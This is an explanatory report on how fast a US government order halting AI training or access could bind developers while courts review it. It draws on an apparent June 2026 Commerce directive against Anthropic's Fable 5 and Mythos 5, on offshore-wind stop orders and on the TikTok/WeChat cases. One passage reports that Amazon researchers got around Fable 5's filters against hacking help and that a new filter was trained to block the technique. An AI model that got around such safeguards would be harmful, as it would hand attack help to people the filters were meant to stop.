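# How fast a US emergency order to halt AI development could take effect while courts review it

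## What a halt order is and when it has taken effect

A halt order is a government command to one or more developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop training, running or giving access to specified models. Congress has passed no statute specifically for that purpose, so an administration facing a crisis, such as a model that can break into power grids, would have to rely on an older emergency or trade statute. The developer might well sue. Engineers would then shut systems down, which can take an evening, while judges decided whether the government had the power to order it, which can take anything from days to years. A long court review would not usually make the halt itself slow, because of what the order is aimed at and what a lawsuit does to it.

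### What could be stopped, and by whom

The most drastic target for an order is a training run, the weeks or months in which thousands of chips adjust the internal numbers of a new model. Developers save copies of the model during the run, so they can usually resume from a recent copy if the run is stopped. The interruption delays the work and costs money but does not destroy the model. An order could instead target public access, the apps and connections through which customers use a finished model, or internal use, where the developer's own staff and software run a model that may never have been on sale.

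These activities differ in how easily anyone can tell that they have stopped. Customers notice within minutes when a model disappears. Nobody outside the company can see that a training run has ended, or that staff have stopped using an internal model, unless the company reports it or the government inspects. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts possible government controls into those on hardware, on the creation of models and on their dissemination. Hardware controls can stop training indirectly, since a developer cannot train without chips. The memorandum has no separate category for internal use, although that is probably the hardest activity to check.

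The President could issue a halt order personally or leave it to an agency such as the Commerce Department. Either order would bind firms before it was argued in court. A state could try something similar under its own law, against firms that its courts can reach. A court could also order a halt if the government or a private party asked for one, but nothing would have to stop until a judge had heard the arguments and ruled. This difference matters a great deal for speed, and most of what follows concerns orders from the President or a federal agency.

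Lawyers who look for an existing legal basis most often name three statutes:

- The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War under which the President can put defence-related orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities".
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which a President who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest.
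- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides which exports need a licence. "Export" here can include showing software to a foreign national inside the United States.

The first of these, the Defense Production Act, is a temporary law. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), described it in February as running through September 2026. Congress has since extended it by only ten weeks, from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500. The President signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

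As of early December, the next step was undecided. Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March, and the White House had suggested March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, filed a motion to advance a shell bill that could carry both a stopgap and the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). September's extension of the Act was in a separate section from the funding provisions, so a new stopgap could extend the funding alone and let most of the Act's powers lapse. A company that received an order under those powers the next day could easily argue, as its first point in court, that they had expired.

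### The three moments

A halt order can "take effect" in three senses. Legal effect begins when disobeying the order becomes unlawful. The operational stop comes when the training or access has actually stopped. In the third sense, the order takes effect once it has survived the courts, meaning the developer has no realistic prospect of a judge blocking it.

Suppose an agency sends a developer a halt order at six on a Friday evening, effective on receipt. Its engineers end the training run and switch off the servers by eleven. On Monday the company sues and asks a judge to block the order immediately. The judge refuses on Thursday, and refuses again in week three after a proper hearing. The company appeals, and in week six the court of appeals rules for the government. The servers stay off the whole time. In this example, the order took legal effect on Friday at six and operations stopped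 five hours later. The order had survived review by both courts after about six weeks, though the company could still turn to the Supreme Court.

In practice, the first two moments can be only hours apart. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The directive arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer late that night, Fortune (2026) reported.

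An order's issuance, its legal effect and the operational stop can come at different times. An order might give the developer ten days to comply, so no one could violate it until those ten days had passed. A developer might also obey slowly, only in part, or not at all, which would delay the operational stop for as long as the government needs to force compliance. A company that hears an order is coming may also stop before it is issued, out of caution or because it shares the concern behind it.

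The third moment is the least clearly defined of the three. Strictly, an order has survived only when the last appeal from a final judgment is over, which may take years. In a crisis, it is more useful to say that an order has survived once the highest court the developer can reach has refused to suspend it while the case continues. The developer may still win eventually, but the halt will stay in force until then. Some orders never meet either definition because the government withdraws them first. Commerce lifted its controls on the two Anthropic models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026).

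### A lawsuit does not suspend the order

A federal order binds from the moment it takes legal effect until a court blocks it, the government withdraws it or it expires. Filing a lawsuit does not by itself put the order on hold.

A large class of agency orders goes straight to a court of appeals under chapter 158 of Title 28. For these orders, filing a petition for review "does not of itself stay or suspend" the order, under section 2349(b), *Jurisdiction of the proceeding*, in the US Code (2022). The court may suspend the order, but a company that applies for an injunction to do so must give the agency at least five days' notice of the hearing. Postponement is not automatic under section 705 of Title 5 either, which covers agency action more generally. An agency "may" postpone its own action when it finds that justice so requires, and a reviewing court "may" postpone the effective date to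 the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury.

It follows that litigation can delay a halt in only two situations.

In the first case, a court acts before the developer has stopped. This requires time between the announcement and the deadline, and the government decides how much. It can make the order effective on receipt, which leaves no time, or it can allow, for example, ten days. A public threat also gives the developer some time. On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In principle, this gave the company three days to go to court, though judges often decline to rule on an order that the government has not yet issued.

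In the second, the developer disobeys and keeps training while it sues, so the date of the operational stop depends on how fast the government can enforce the order. The developer may face penalties if it loses. Rozenshtein, drawing on the lawyer Charlie Bullock, thought that a company resisting a formal order under the Defense Production Act would most likely comply under protest, because the Act carries criminal penalties. It would also ask at once for a temporary court order, which judges sometimes grant within days. This is a forecast by two informed lawyers, and it concerned a demand that Anthropic supply its models to the military, which is close to the opposite of a halt. Still, the reasoning about criminal penalties applies to any order backed by them.

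Outside those two situations, a developer's victory in court cuts short a halt that has already begun. The machines may have been off for four days or for forty, and the ruling lets the company turn them on again. Whether that defeats the purpose of the order depends on what the purpose was. Four days may be enough to fix a security hole, but they would do little about a model that the government thinks is too dangerous to exist.

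### The court orders, and the path upward

A challenge to federal action normally starts before a single judge in a federal trial court (a district court). The loser can go to a court of appeals, where three judges usually sit, and then to the Supreme Court. Congress has provided direct review for some agency actions, which means the case starts in a court of appeals. Appeals take time, "sometimes a little; sometimes a lot", as Chief Justice Roberts (2009) wrote in *Nken v. Holder*, and a ruling can come too late to be useful. Judges in all these courts therefore have several ways to decide whether the halt applies while the case continues.

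A temporary restraining order (TRO) is the fastest of these court orders. A judge can grant one within hours or days, after a quick look at the plaintiff's chances of winning and the harm to each side, to preserve the situation until a fuller hearing. A preliminary injunction follows that hearing and forbids or requires conduct until the judge decides the case. Both are directed at particular people, so a TRO against a halt order would typically forbid the Commerce Secretary, or whoever had issued the halt order, from enforcing it.

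A stay suspends a ruling or an order without commanding anyone. Section 705 allows similar relief against agency action. A preliminary injunction stops officials from enforcing a measure, while relief under section 705 delays when the measure takes effect. Just Security, a law and policy journal, drew this contrast from Jonathan Mitchell, a former Texas solicitor general. A stay can help either side. The developer can go back to work if a court stays the halt order, but the order is back in force if a higher court stays the injunction that protected the developer.

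An administrative stay is a short stay that gives judges time to read the papers. Such stays do not usually reflect any view of who is right, as Justice Barrett explained in *United States v. Texas*, a 2024 case about a Texas law on the removal of noncitizens. They can still have large effects, and that case shows how quickly a law's legal status can change. Judge David Ezra, in the trial court, issued an injunction blocking the law on February 29. Two days later, on a Saturday, a court of appeals panel voted 2–1 for an administrative stay of that injunction and left other judges to decide on a longer stay, as LexisNexis (2024) recounted. On Monday, March 4, the law's challengers applied to Justice Samuel Alito, who handles urgent applications from that part of the country, and on March 19 the Supreme Court denied their application, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *United States v.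 Texas* (2024). Three levels of court had acted in nineteen days, but the court of appeals had still not decided whether the law should stay blocked during the appeal.

The Texas dispute concerned a state law, with the federal government among the challengers, so it doesn't predict how a halt order would fare in court, but the mechanics are the same. If the judge in the invented developer's case grants the preliminary injunction in week three instead of refusing it, the company can restart its training run that afternoon from the copy it saved on the first Friday. If the court of appeals then issues an administrative stay of the injunction two days later, the halt order binds again and the company has to stop, but the two days of training were lawful.

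## From emergency declaration to a binding order

A developer has nothing to challenge until the government issues an order, and the longest route to one has five steps. The President declares a national emergency and delegates power to an agency. The agency then drafts the order, delivers it to the developer and sets when it takes effect. Officials can skip or combine most of these steps. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went from a warning about a security flaw to a binding order in roughly a day, without declaring an emergency.

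### When the President has to declare an emergency

Of the three statutes lawyers most often name, only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires an emergency declaration. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure. The President signs a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The President must also name the statutory powers the government will use, either in the declaration or in a later order. Congress does not vote beforehand, and there is no waiting period. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto it.

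A single document can therefore declare the emergency, delegate the power and prohibit the conduct on the same day. The President may not need a new declaration. In Executive Order 13873, signed in 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. In August 2020 he relied on that emergency to sign orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. The White House chose to allow 45 days before the bans began, a delay the statute did not require.

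The harder part is meeting the requirement that the threat come at least in substantial part from abroad. If an American company had built the dangerous model in California, government lawyers would have to tie the danger to foreign hackers, thieves or customers. The requirement affects an order's chances in court much more than how soon the order binds.

| Statute | Does it need an emergency declaration? | Who can issue the order? |
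|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes, though an existing one may do | The President, or an agency with a written delegation |
| Defense Production Act | No, but controlling the general civilian supply of a material takes a presidential finding that it is scarce and essential to defence | For most industrial goods and services, the Commerce Department, under a 2012 executive order |
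| Export Control Reform Act | No | The Commerce Department |

Delegation would rarely cost any time under the last two statutes, because Commerce already holds the powers.

### What officials can leave out

The slowest part of ordinary regulation is notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments for a month or more, and then publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A halt order can avoid these steps. The requirement does not apply to the President, and agencies can claim exceptions for foreign affairs and for good cause. An order to a single named firm is often not a "rule" at all. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's export functions from the ordinary rule-making procedure.

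To act quickly, Commerce usually sends a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect immediately, as Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and it does not publish them. Commerce's regulations also allow officials to give the notice orally if they follow it with a written one within two working days.

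An order to a named firm doesn't have to wait for publication in the Federal Register either. Publication matters for people who would otherwise have no way of knowing about a rule. A company that has received the order already has actual notice of its terms, so an objection that the order had not yet been published would fail.

Officials can also skip review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that the June order to Anthropic had not gone through this review and did not need to.

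The remaining step is drafting the order. The drafters must identify the firms, models and activity it covers and set a start date. This is quick when the order targets two named products. It is much slower when the order covers "the most capable models" across an industry, because the drafters then need a threshold, perhaps based on the computing power used in training or scores on dangerous tasks, and every firm near that threshold will argue about where to set it.

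### The day before the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around those filters. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

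Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises reporting by Politico, puts the effort at about 24 hours and lists Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those involved. But a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern time on Friday, giving it 90 minutes to take down both models over an unspecified national security threat. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first answer was no, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused.

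On either account, officials asked for a shutdown without a formal order, and the models stayed up. If the 1pm call happened as the Anthropic source described it, both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30pm.

The government may need more than a day to write another such order, because Commerce may well have started preparing this one before Jassy spoke to Bessent. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Kessler also told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on Commerce's evaluation of the risks.

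### From the letter to the shutdown

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. Lutnick told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties.

Axios reported that users had lost access by about 10pm. That was roughly nine hours after the reported phone call and less than five hours after the letter. Amodei and colleagues had spent part of the day arguing with officials that other models could do the same things, so turning the models off may have taken much less time than deciding to do it.

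Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. A customer that later sued alleged that Commerce gave it about 90 minutes after issuing the order, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The source at Anthropic said the 90 minutes were given in the earlier phone call, and the company has said that the order took effect immediately. If either the customer or Anthropic is right, some foreign users still had access for a few hours after it became unlawful. The government does not appear to have punished anyone for that.

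Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. A government may therefore be able to cause a complete halt without ordering one, by prohibiting something the firm cannot separate from the rest of its business.

For several days, outsiders could not read the order. Reuters saw a copy on Monday, June 15, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Until then, customers who wanted to sue had only Anthropic's description of the order.

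### How the directive ended

The controls ended through negotiation. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials on Monday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, with the controls still in place, but resumed later that week.

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The controls on Fable 5, the model the public had been using, did not change.

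Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day, but promised only to restore it as quickly as possible on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

By then Anthropic had made concessions. It had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. So the eighteen-day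 halt gave the government bargaining power, which it used, whether or not the original complaint had merit.

### The lawsuits that did and did not happen

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would also seek an order to stop the government from enforcing the directive in the meantime.

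The complaint mainly claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute. It also argued that the models might count as "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts from the powers it gives the President. The harm it alleged was ground lost to competitors during a suspension, which it said "cannot be regained after the fact".

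Legion sued eleven days after the letter and seven days after its publication. Seven days after the suit, the directive was no longer in effect. Legion then dropped the case, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, recounts in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. A company in Legion's position could have moved faster, and some plaintiffs ask for a temporary restraining order on the day they file, but the models had already gone offline on the first evening.

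Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the directive. It was not a party to Legion's case, and when a reporter asked about that case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". The law firm Mayer Brown reviewed the episode on the day the controls ended, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and described only Legion's challenge. Anthropic was willing to litigate, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Presumably it thought that talking would bring the models back sooner, and it may have been right.

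### An order on doubtful legal ground

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

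Lawyers' main doubt was whether Anthropic had "exported" anything, since someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model, its code or its weights. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Lawyers also questioned whether a provision about military intelligence in a handful of countries could justify excluding all foreigners.

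Commerce could reply that access can reveal part of the model itself, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations treat comparable software differently. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

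Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On the evening of June 12, Anthropic issued a statement that called the government's reasoning inadequate and its process unfair, but also said the company was complying. Any weakness in the letter's legal basis would matter once a judge reviewed it, and none had done so by 10pm that Friday.

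### What the June case leaves open

The directive is the best available evidence on speed, but it is a single case, concerning customers' and employees' access to two models at one company. Anthropic could keep training other models, and its American staff could still lawfully use these two.

An order against Anthropic was also unusually easy to enforce. Anthropic says publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and it had worked with security agencies for months. Its customers could see that it had complied, but they couldn't see whether a developer had halted a training run. A developer that rejected the government's power to block deployments might behave differently.

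Export law is poorly suited to stopping training. A licence requirement could keep foreign researchers away from a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which would hurt the leading developers because they employ many such researchers. But a team of US citizens training a model in an American data centre exports nothing, and Commerce would need a different statute to stop them.

If the list of firms is short, Commerce could send the same letter to every leading developer in an afternoon. It is harder to predict how quickly they would all comply, because each would have its own lawyers and the firm that kept going longest would gain on the rest. A little evidence suggests that firms might cooperate. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies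 now knew his bureau had tools to limit model releases if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process. One order may make the next request easier to enforce, and some firms may hold back without receiving an order.

### Stopping a training run

No public case shows how long a government-ordered stop to training takes, but the engineering is well understood, and stopping is easier than the rest of the process.

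In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's weights. A step usually takes seconds, and engineers can end the run after any step. They would normally save one more checkpoint first, which is a copy they can resume from. It holds the weights, the running averages that guide the adjustments, and the current place in the data.

Saving a checkpoint of a model in training is quick. A common training method stores about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would therefore be about 14 terabytes. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models described a storage system that could sustain 2 terabytes per second, which would save that checkpoint in about seven seconds. Storage twenty times slower would take a little over two minutes.

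The engineers then end the job, and the chips go idle without having to be switched off. Operators of a very large cluster may prefer to wind it down gradually, because a sudden drop in demand can strain the local power supply. Meta saw its power use swing by tens of megawatts when its chips paused together, and newer clusters are much larger. The whole procedure should still take minutes, or perhaps an hour if the engineers are careful.

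Restarting after a short stop is also routine. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or between eight and nine a day, most of them caused by faulty equipment. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the interruptions took up less than 130 hours in total, an average of under 17 minutes each.

In a real halt, a frontier developer would spend most of the hours deciding what to stop. It runs many jobs at once, including small experiments, tests of finished models and further training of models already on sale, often in several data centres and partly on rented machines. If the order covers only "training" of a named model, the developer has to work out which of these jobs count. A cautious company might stop them all that evening and decide later which ones the order covers, much as Anthropic cut off its American customers because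 it couldn't tell them from the others.

A long halt is harder to undo than a short one. The saved checkpoint would remain usable, but idle chips are expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at two dollars per chip per hour, would cost $4.8 million a day. After a week or two, the company would probably use the chips for work the order did not forbid, and it would have to free them again before resuming the training run.

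## Asking a trial court to block the order

A developer that wants its chips running again has to persuade a federal trial judge. It files a complaint explaining why the halt order is unlawful, and a motion asking the judge to block the order before ruling on the complaint. Companies often file both within a day or two and ask for every kind of temporary relief at once. In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic requested a temporary restraining order (TRO), a preliminary injunction or a stay, and a California judge granted the injunction, according to the filings listed by Law360.

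The closest recent parallels to a halt order come from offshore wind. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department suspended all five wind farms under construction off the East Coast because their turbines might interfere with radar, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Suspends Offshore Wind Leases in New Setback for Industry* (2025). The orders took effect at once, ran for 90 days and could be extended. They stopped projects on which the developers had spent billions of dollars. All five developers sued and won. Their cases are a good guide to how trial judges handle sudden stop orders, although a partly trained AI model is harder to understand than a partly built wind farm.

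### From the motion to the injunction

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both TROs and preliminary injunctions. The company supports its motion with sworn statements, usually from executives, about what has stopped and what each day costs. It must also notify the government unless it qualifies for a TRO without notice. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, that requires sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard, and the company's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the judge should not require it.

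A developer could rarely use that exception against the Commerce Department, because government lawyers are easy to reach at short notice and the company would gain nothing by surprising them. The company's lawyers would instead email the papers to the Justice Department and ask the judge for a hearing within a day or two.

A TRO granted without notice expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it by up to another 14 days for good cause, or longer if the government agrees. Meanwhile, under the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the hearing on a preliminary injunction takes priority over nearly everything else on the judge's calendar, and the government can give two days' notice and ask the judge to lift the TRO. Rule 65 sets no explicit time limit for a TRO granted after notice, but appeals courts tend to treat one that lasts too long as an injunction, which the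 government can appeal.

A preliminary injunction always requires notice, and the rule gives the judge no deadline for deciding whether to grant it.

A request for a TRO can stall, as it did for Dominion Energy, which was building the largest of the five wind farms, off the coast of Virginia. Dominion sued and asked for a TRO on Tuesday, December 23, the day after the order. Judge Jamar Walker set a hearing for the following Monday, and the government filed its opposition on Saturday. On Sunday, Walker cancelled the hearing, converted the request into one for a preliminary injunction and set a new hearing for January 16, more than three weeks after Dominion sued. He also told the government to send him any classified information behind the order by January 9. That same Sunday, Dominion asked him to reconsider, and he refused within hours, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation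 Clearinghouse's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Department of the Interior*.

The last step is the security bond, a sum the company puts up to cover the government's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. In March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to ask for security whenever someone sought an injunction against them. The bond has not been much of an obstacle. Walker's *Order* (2026) set Dominion's bond at $100, on a project that had already cost about $8.9 billion. A judge would also find it hard to put a dollar figure on the government's loss in an AI case, because the government would be claiming a danger to the public.

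A TRO exists to keep things as they are while the judge considers the case. Unlike with the turbines, blocking a halt order on AI could allow a model's release, which can be hard to undo. If a judge restores public access for two weeks and the government turns out to be right about the danger, nobody can reverse what users did in that time. Resuming a training run is usually less drastic, because the developer can store the result without releasing it. A cautious judge might therefore allow training to resume while refusing to restore access.

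### The four-part test

Judges decide these motions under *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 Supreme Court case. The company has to show that it is likely to win in the end, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Court called a preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right", a line repeated in an opinion in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI (posted by Law360). Some courts, including those in California, may accept "serious questions" about the order's legality instead of a likely win if the hardships fall much more heavily on the company.

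**Likely success.** The judge mostly asks whether the agency had the power to issue the order and gave adequate reasons for it. Whether the model is dangerous matters less at this point. The wind companies won because the government's reasons were inadequate. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means unreasoned. The government had approved the wind projects after years of review and then stopped them with short, nearly identical orders. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) compared the five rulings and found that the judges relied on this statute alone and declined to decide whether the orders also exceeded the agency's powers or violated the companies' right to a fair procedure.

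A developer might not be able to copy that argument, because the Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's export functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. A developer fighting an is-informed letter would probably have to argue that Commerce had gone beyond the export statute altogether, as Legion LegalTech did in June, or had violated the Constitution. Those arguments are harder to win than a claim that the agency didn't explain its decision. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a developer can still make the easier argument when an agency issues the order, though not against the President personally.

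**Irreparable harm** is harm that a court could not put right later, usually by awarding money. Lost training time looks at first like an ordinary business loss, because the saved checkpoint survives and the company can estimate what its idle chips cost.

The government made a similar argument about the wind projects. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, government lawyers said the developers' losses were purely economic and suggested that they could eventually sue for breach of contract. The judges disagreed. According to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026), Sunrise Wind, off New York, reported losing $2.5 million a day, and Judge Royce Lamberth held that 90 days of idleness would harm it irreparably. He cited delays and the loss of the specialised ships that install turbines. Those ships are scarce, and a project that misses its slot may wait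 a long time for another.

The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cost $4.8 million a day, nearly twice Sunrise's figure. Unlike a wind farm that loses a ship, though, a developer would normally keep its chips. Its better argument is that a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months, so a month's halt could use up much of the period in which the model is worth most, and no court could calculate afterwards which customers would have stayed. The developer may also have no government contract to sue on, whereas the wind companies held federal leases. Since federal agencies are generally immune from ordinary claims for damages, the developer might never recover money lost to the halt. Courts disagree about how much weight to give losses that can't be recovered.

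This argument is respectable but weaker than the wind companies' version. In September 2025, Lamberth said of an earlier order against another project, Revolution Wind, that if it missed its deadlines, "the entire enterprise could collapse", according to CT Mirror (2025). Few judges would believe that a month-long halt could do that to a leading AI company. A small start-up with one model and one training run might persuade them more easily.

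**Hardship and the public interest.** When the government is the defendant, these two parts largely merge, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's. The case for a halt order would also be strongest on these parts. In *Winter*, a security case, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court threw out the limits that the Navy had challenged. It held that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals, even if that harm was likely, and it gave great weight to sworn statements from senior naval officers.

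A Commerce official who swore that a model could help people hack into power grids would expect similar treatment from a judge, though the wind cases show when a judge might refuse it.

### Security claims and evidence only the judge sees

According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the government asked for nearly absolute deference on national security in the wind cases and argued that security should essentially override the rest of the *Winter* test. One of its lawyers wrote, "The public interest in national security outweighs Revolution Wind's alleged economic harms," as quoted in News From The States' *‘Specific’ Revolution Wind national security risks remain classified in court documents* (2026).

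Most of the support for that claim was secret. A Defense Department official, Dale Marks, submitted an eight-page statement that was almost entirely blacked out in the public version. Lamberth received classified material on Saturday, January 10, two days before the hearing. In this procedure, called *ex parte, in camera* review, the judge reads the evidence in private and the other side does not see it. In Dominion's case, Walker also ordered the government to say whether it would share the material with Dominion representatives who held security clearances. AI developers that work with security agencies may well have cleared staff, and would presumably ask for the same access.

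A company cannot easily rebut evidence it has not seen, but by January 16, three judges had ruled against the government after seeing the details withheld from the public, Fortune reported. One was appointed by President Trump and another by President Reagan. "Ordinarily a national security risk would weigh heavily in the government's favor," Walker said, according to E&E News' *Trump's offshore wind blockade suffers a third legal blow*, but he found that the evidence did not justify that weight here.

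The judges didn't need expertise in radar to reach this result. The stated danger came from operating turbines, yet the orders stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running. Judge Brian Murphy called that "irrational". Several judges noticed that the military had briefed the Interior Department about a month before the suspension, which made the matter look less urgent. The government had also been unwilling to discuss fixes with the companies. The law firm Jones Day adds in *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) that the agency never explained which new concerns justified overturning its earlier approvals.

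A developer would look for similar mismatches. An order might cut off the public because a model helps hackers, but let thousands of the company's own staff keep using it. Or it might single out one company when its rivals sell models that can do the same thing. Anthropic said the June directive did this. A judge can understand either objection without knowing how a model works.

Judges may still defer to the government when it supports an order with detailed evidence. Troutman Pepper Locke says it is unknown whether the government would still have lost if it had presented a detailed analysis of each site. An AI agency would have a much stronger case if it could show the judge a working attack that the model produced in a government test than if it offered only a page of assertions. Classified evidence can also help the government by delaying a ruling, even if it does not persuade the judge.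 Walker gave the government twelve days to produce its classified material, and Dominion could not resume construction in the meantime.

### WeChat and TikTok: rulings before the deadline

President Trump signed his orders against the two apps on August 6, 2020, but the Commerce Department waited until Friday, September 18, near the end of the 45-day delay, to publish the list of forbidden transactions. The WeChat prohibitions were to take effect that Sunday.

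A group of American WeChat users had sued in August, so Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, already knew the case when the list came out. Her preliminary injunction was dated the next day, Saturday, September 19. Beeler accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for every American user addressed them. She also found serious questions about whether the ban violated the users' freedom of speech. Her injunction protected users across the country, which would be harder for a judge to order today.

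TikTok's case moved almost as fast. Commerce had planned to ban new downloads from the same Sunday but postponed the ban for a week while the company negotiated a deal with Oracle and Walmart. TikTok sued in Washington and asked for an injunction on September 23. Judge Carl Nichols held a hearing on the morning of Sunday, September 27, and blocked the download ban that evening, a few hours before its 11:59pm start. He concluded that the ban probably went beyond the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the President regulate personal communications or "informational materials".

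Commerce had set November 12 as the start date for broader restrictions that would have made TikTok hard to run in the United States. Nichols did not block those in September because they were weeks away. Wendy Beetlestone, a judge in Pennsylvania, blocked them on October 30 in a case brought by three people who made videos on the app. The government had announced three sets of restrictions in advance, and courts blocked all three before they took effect.

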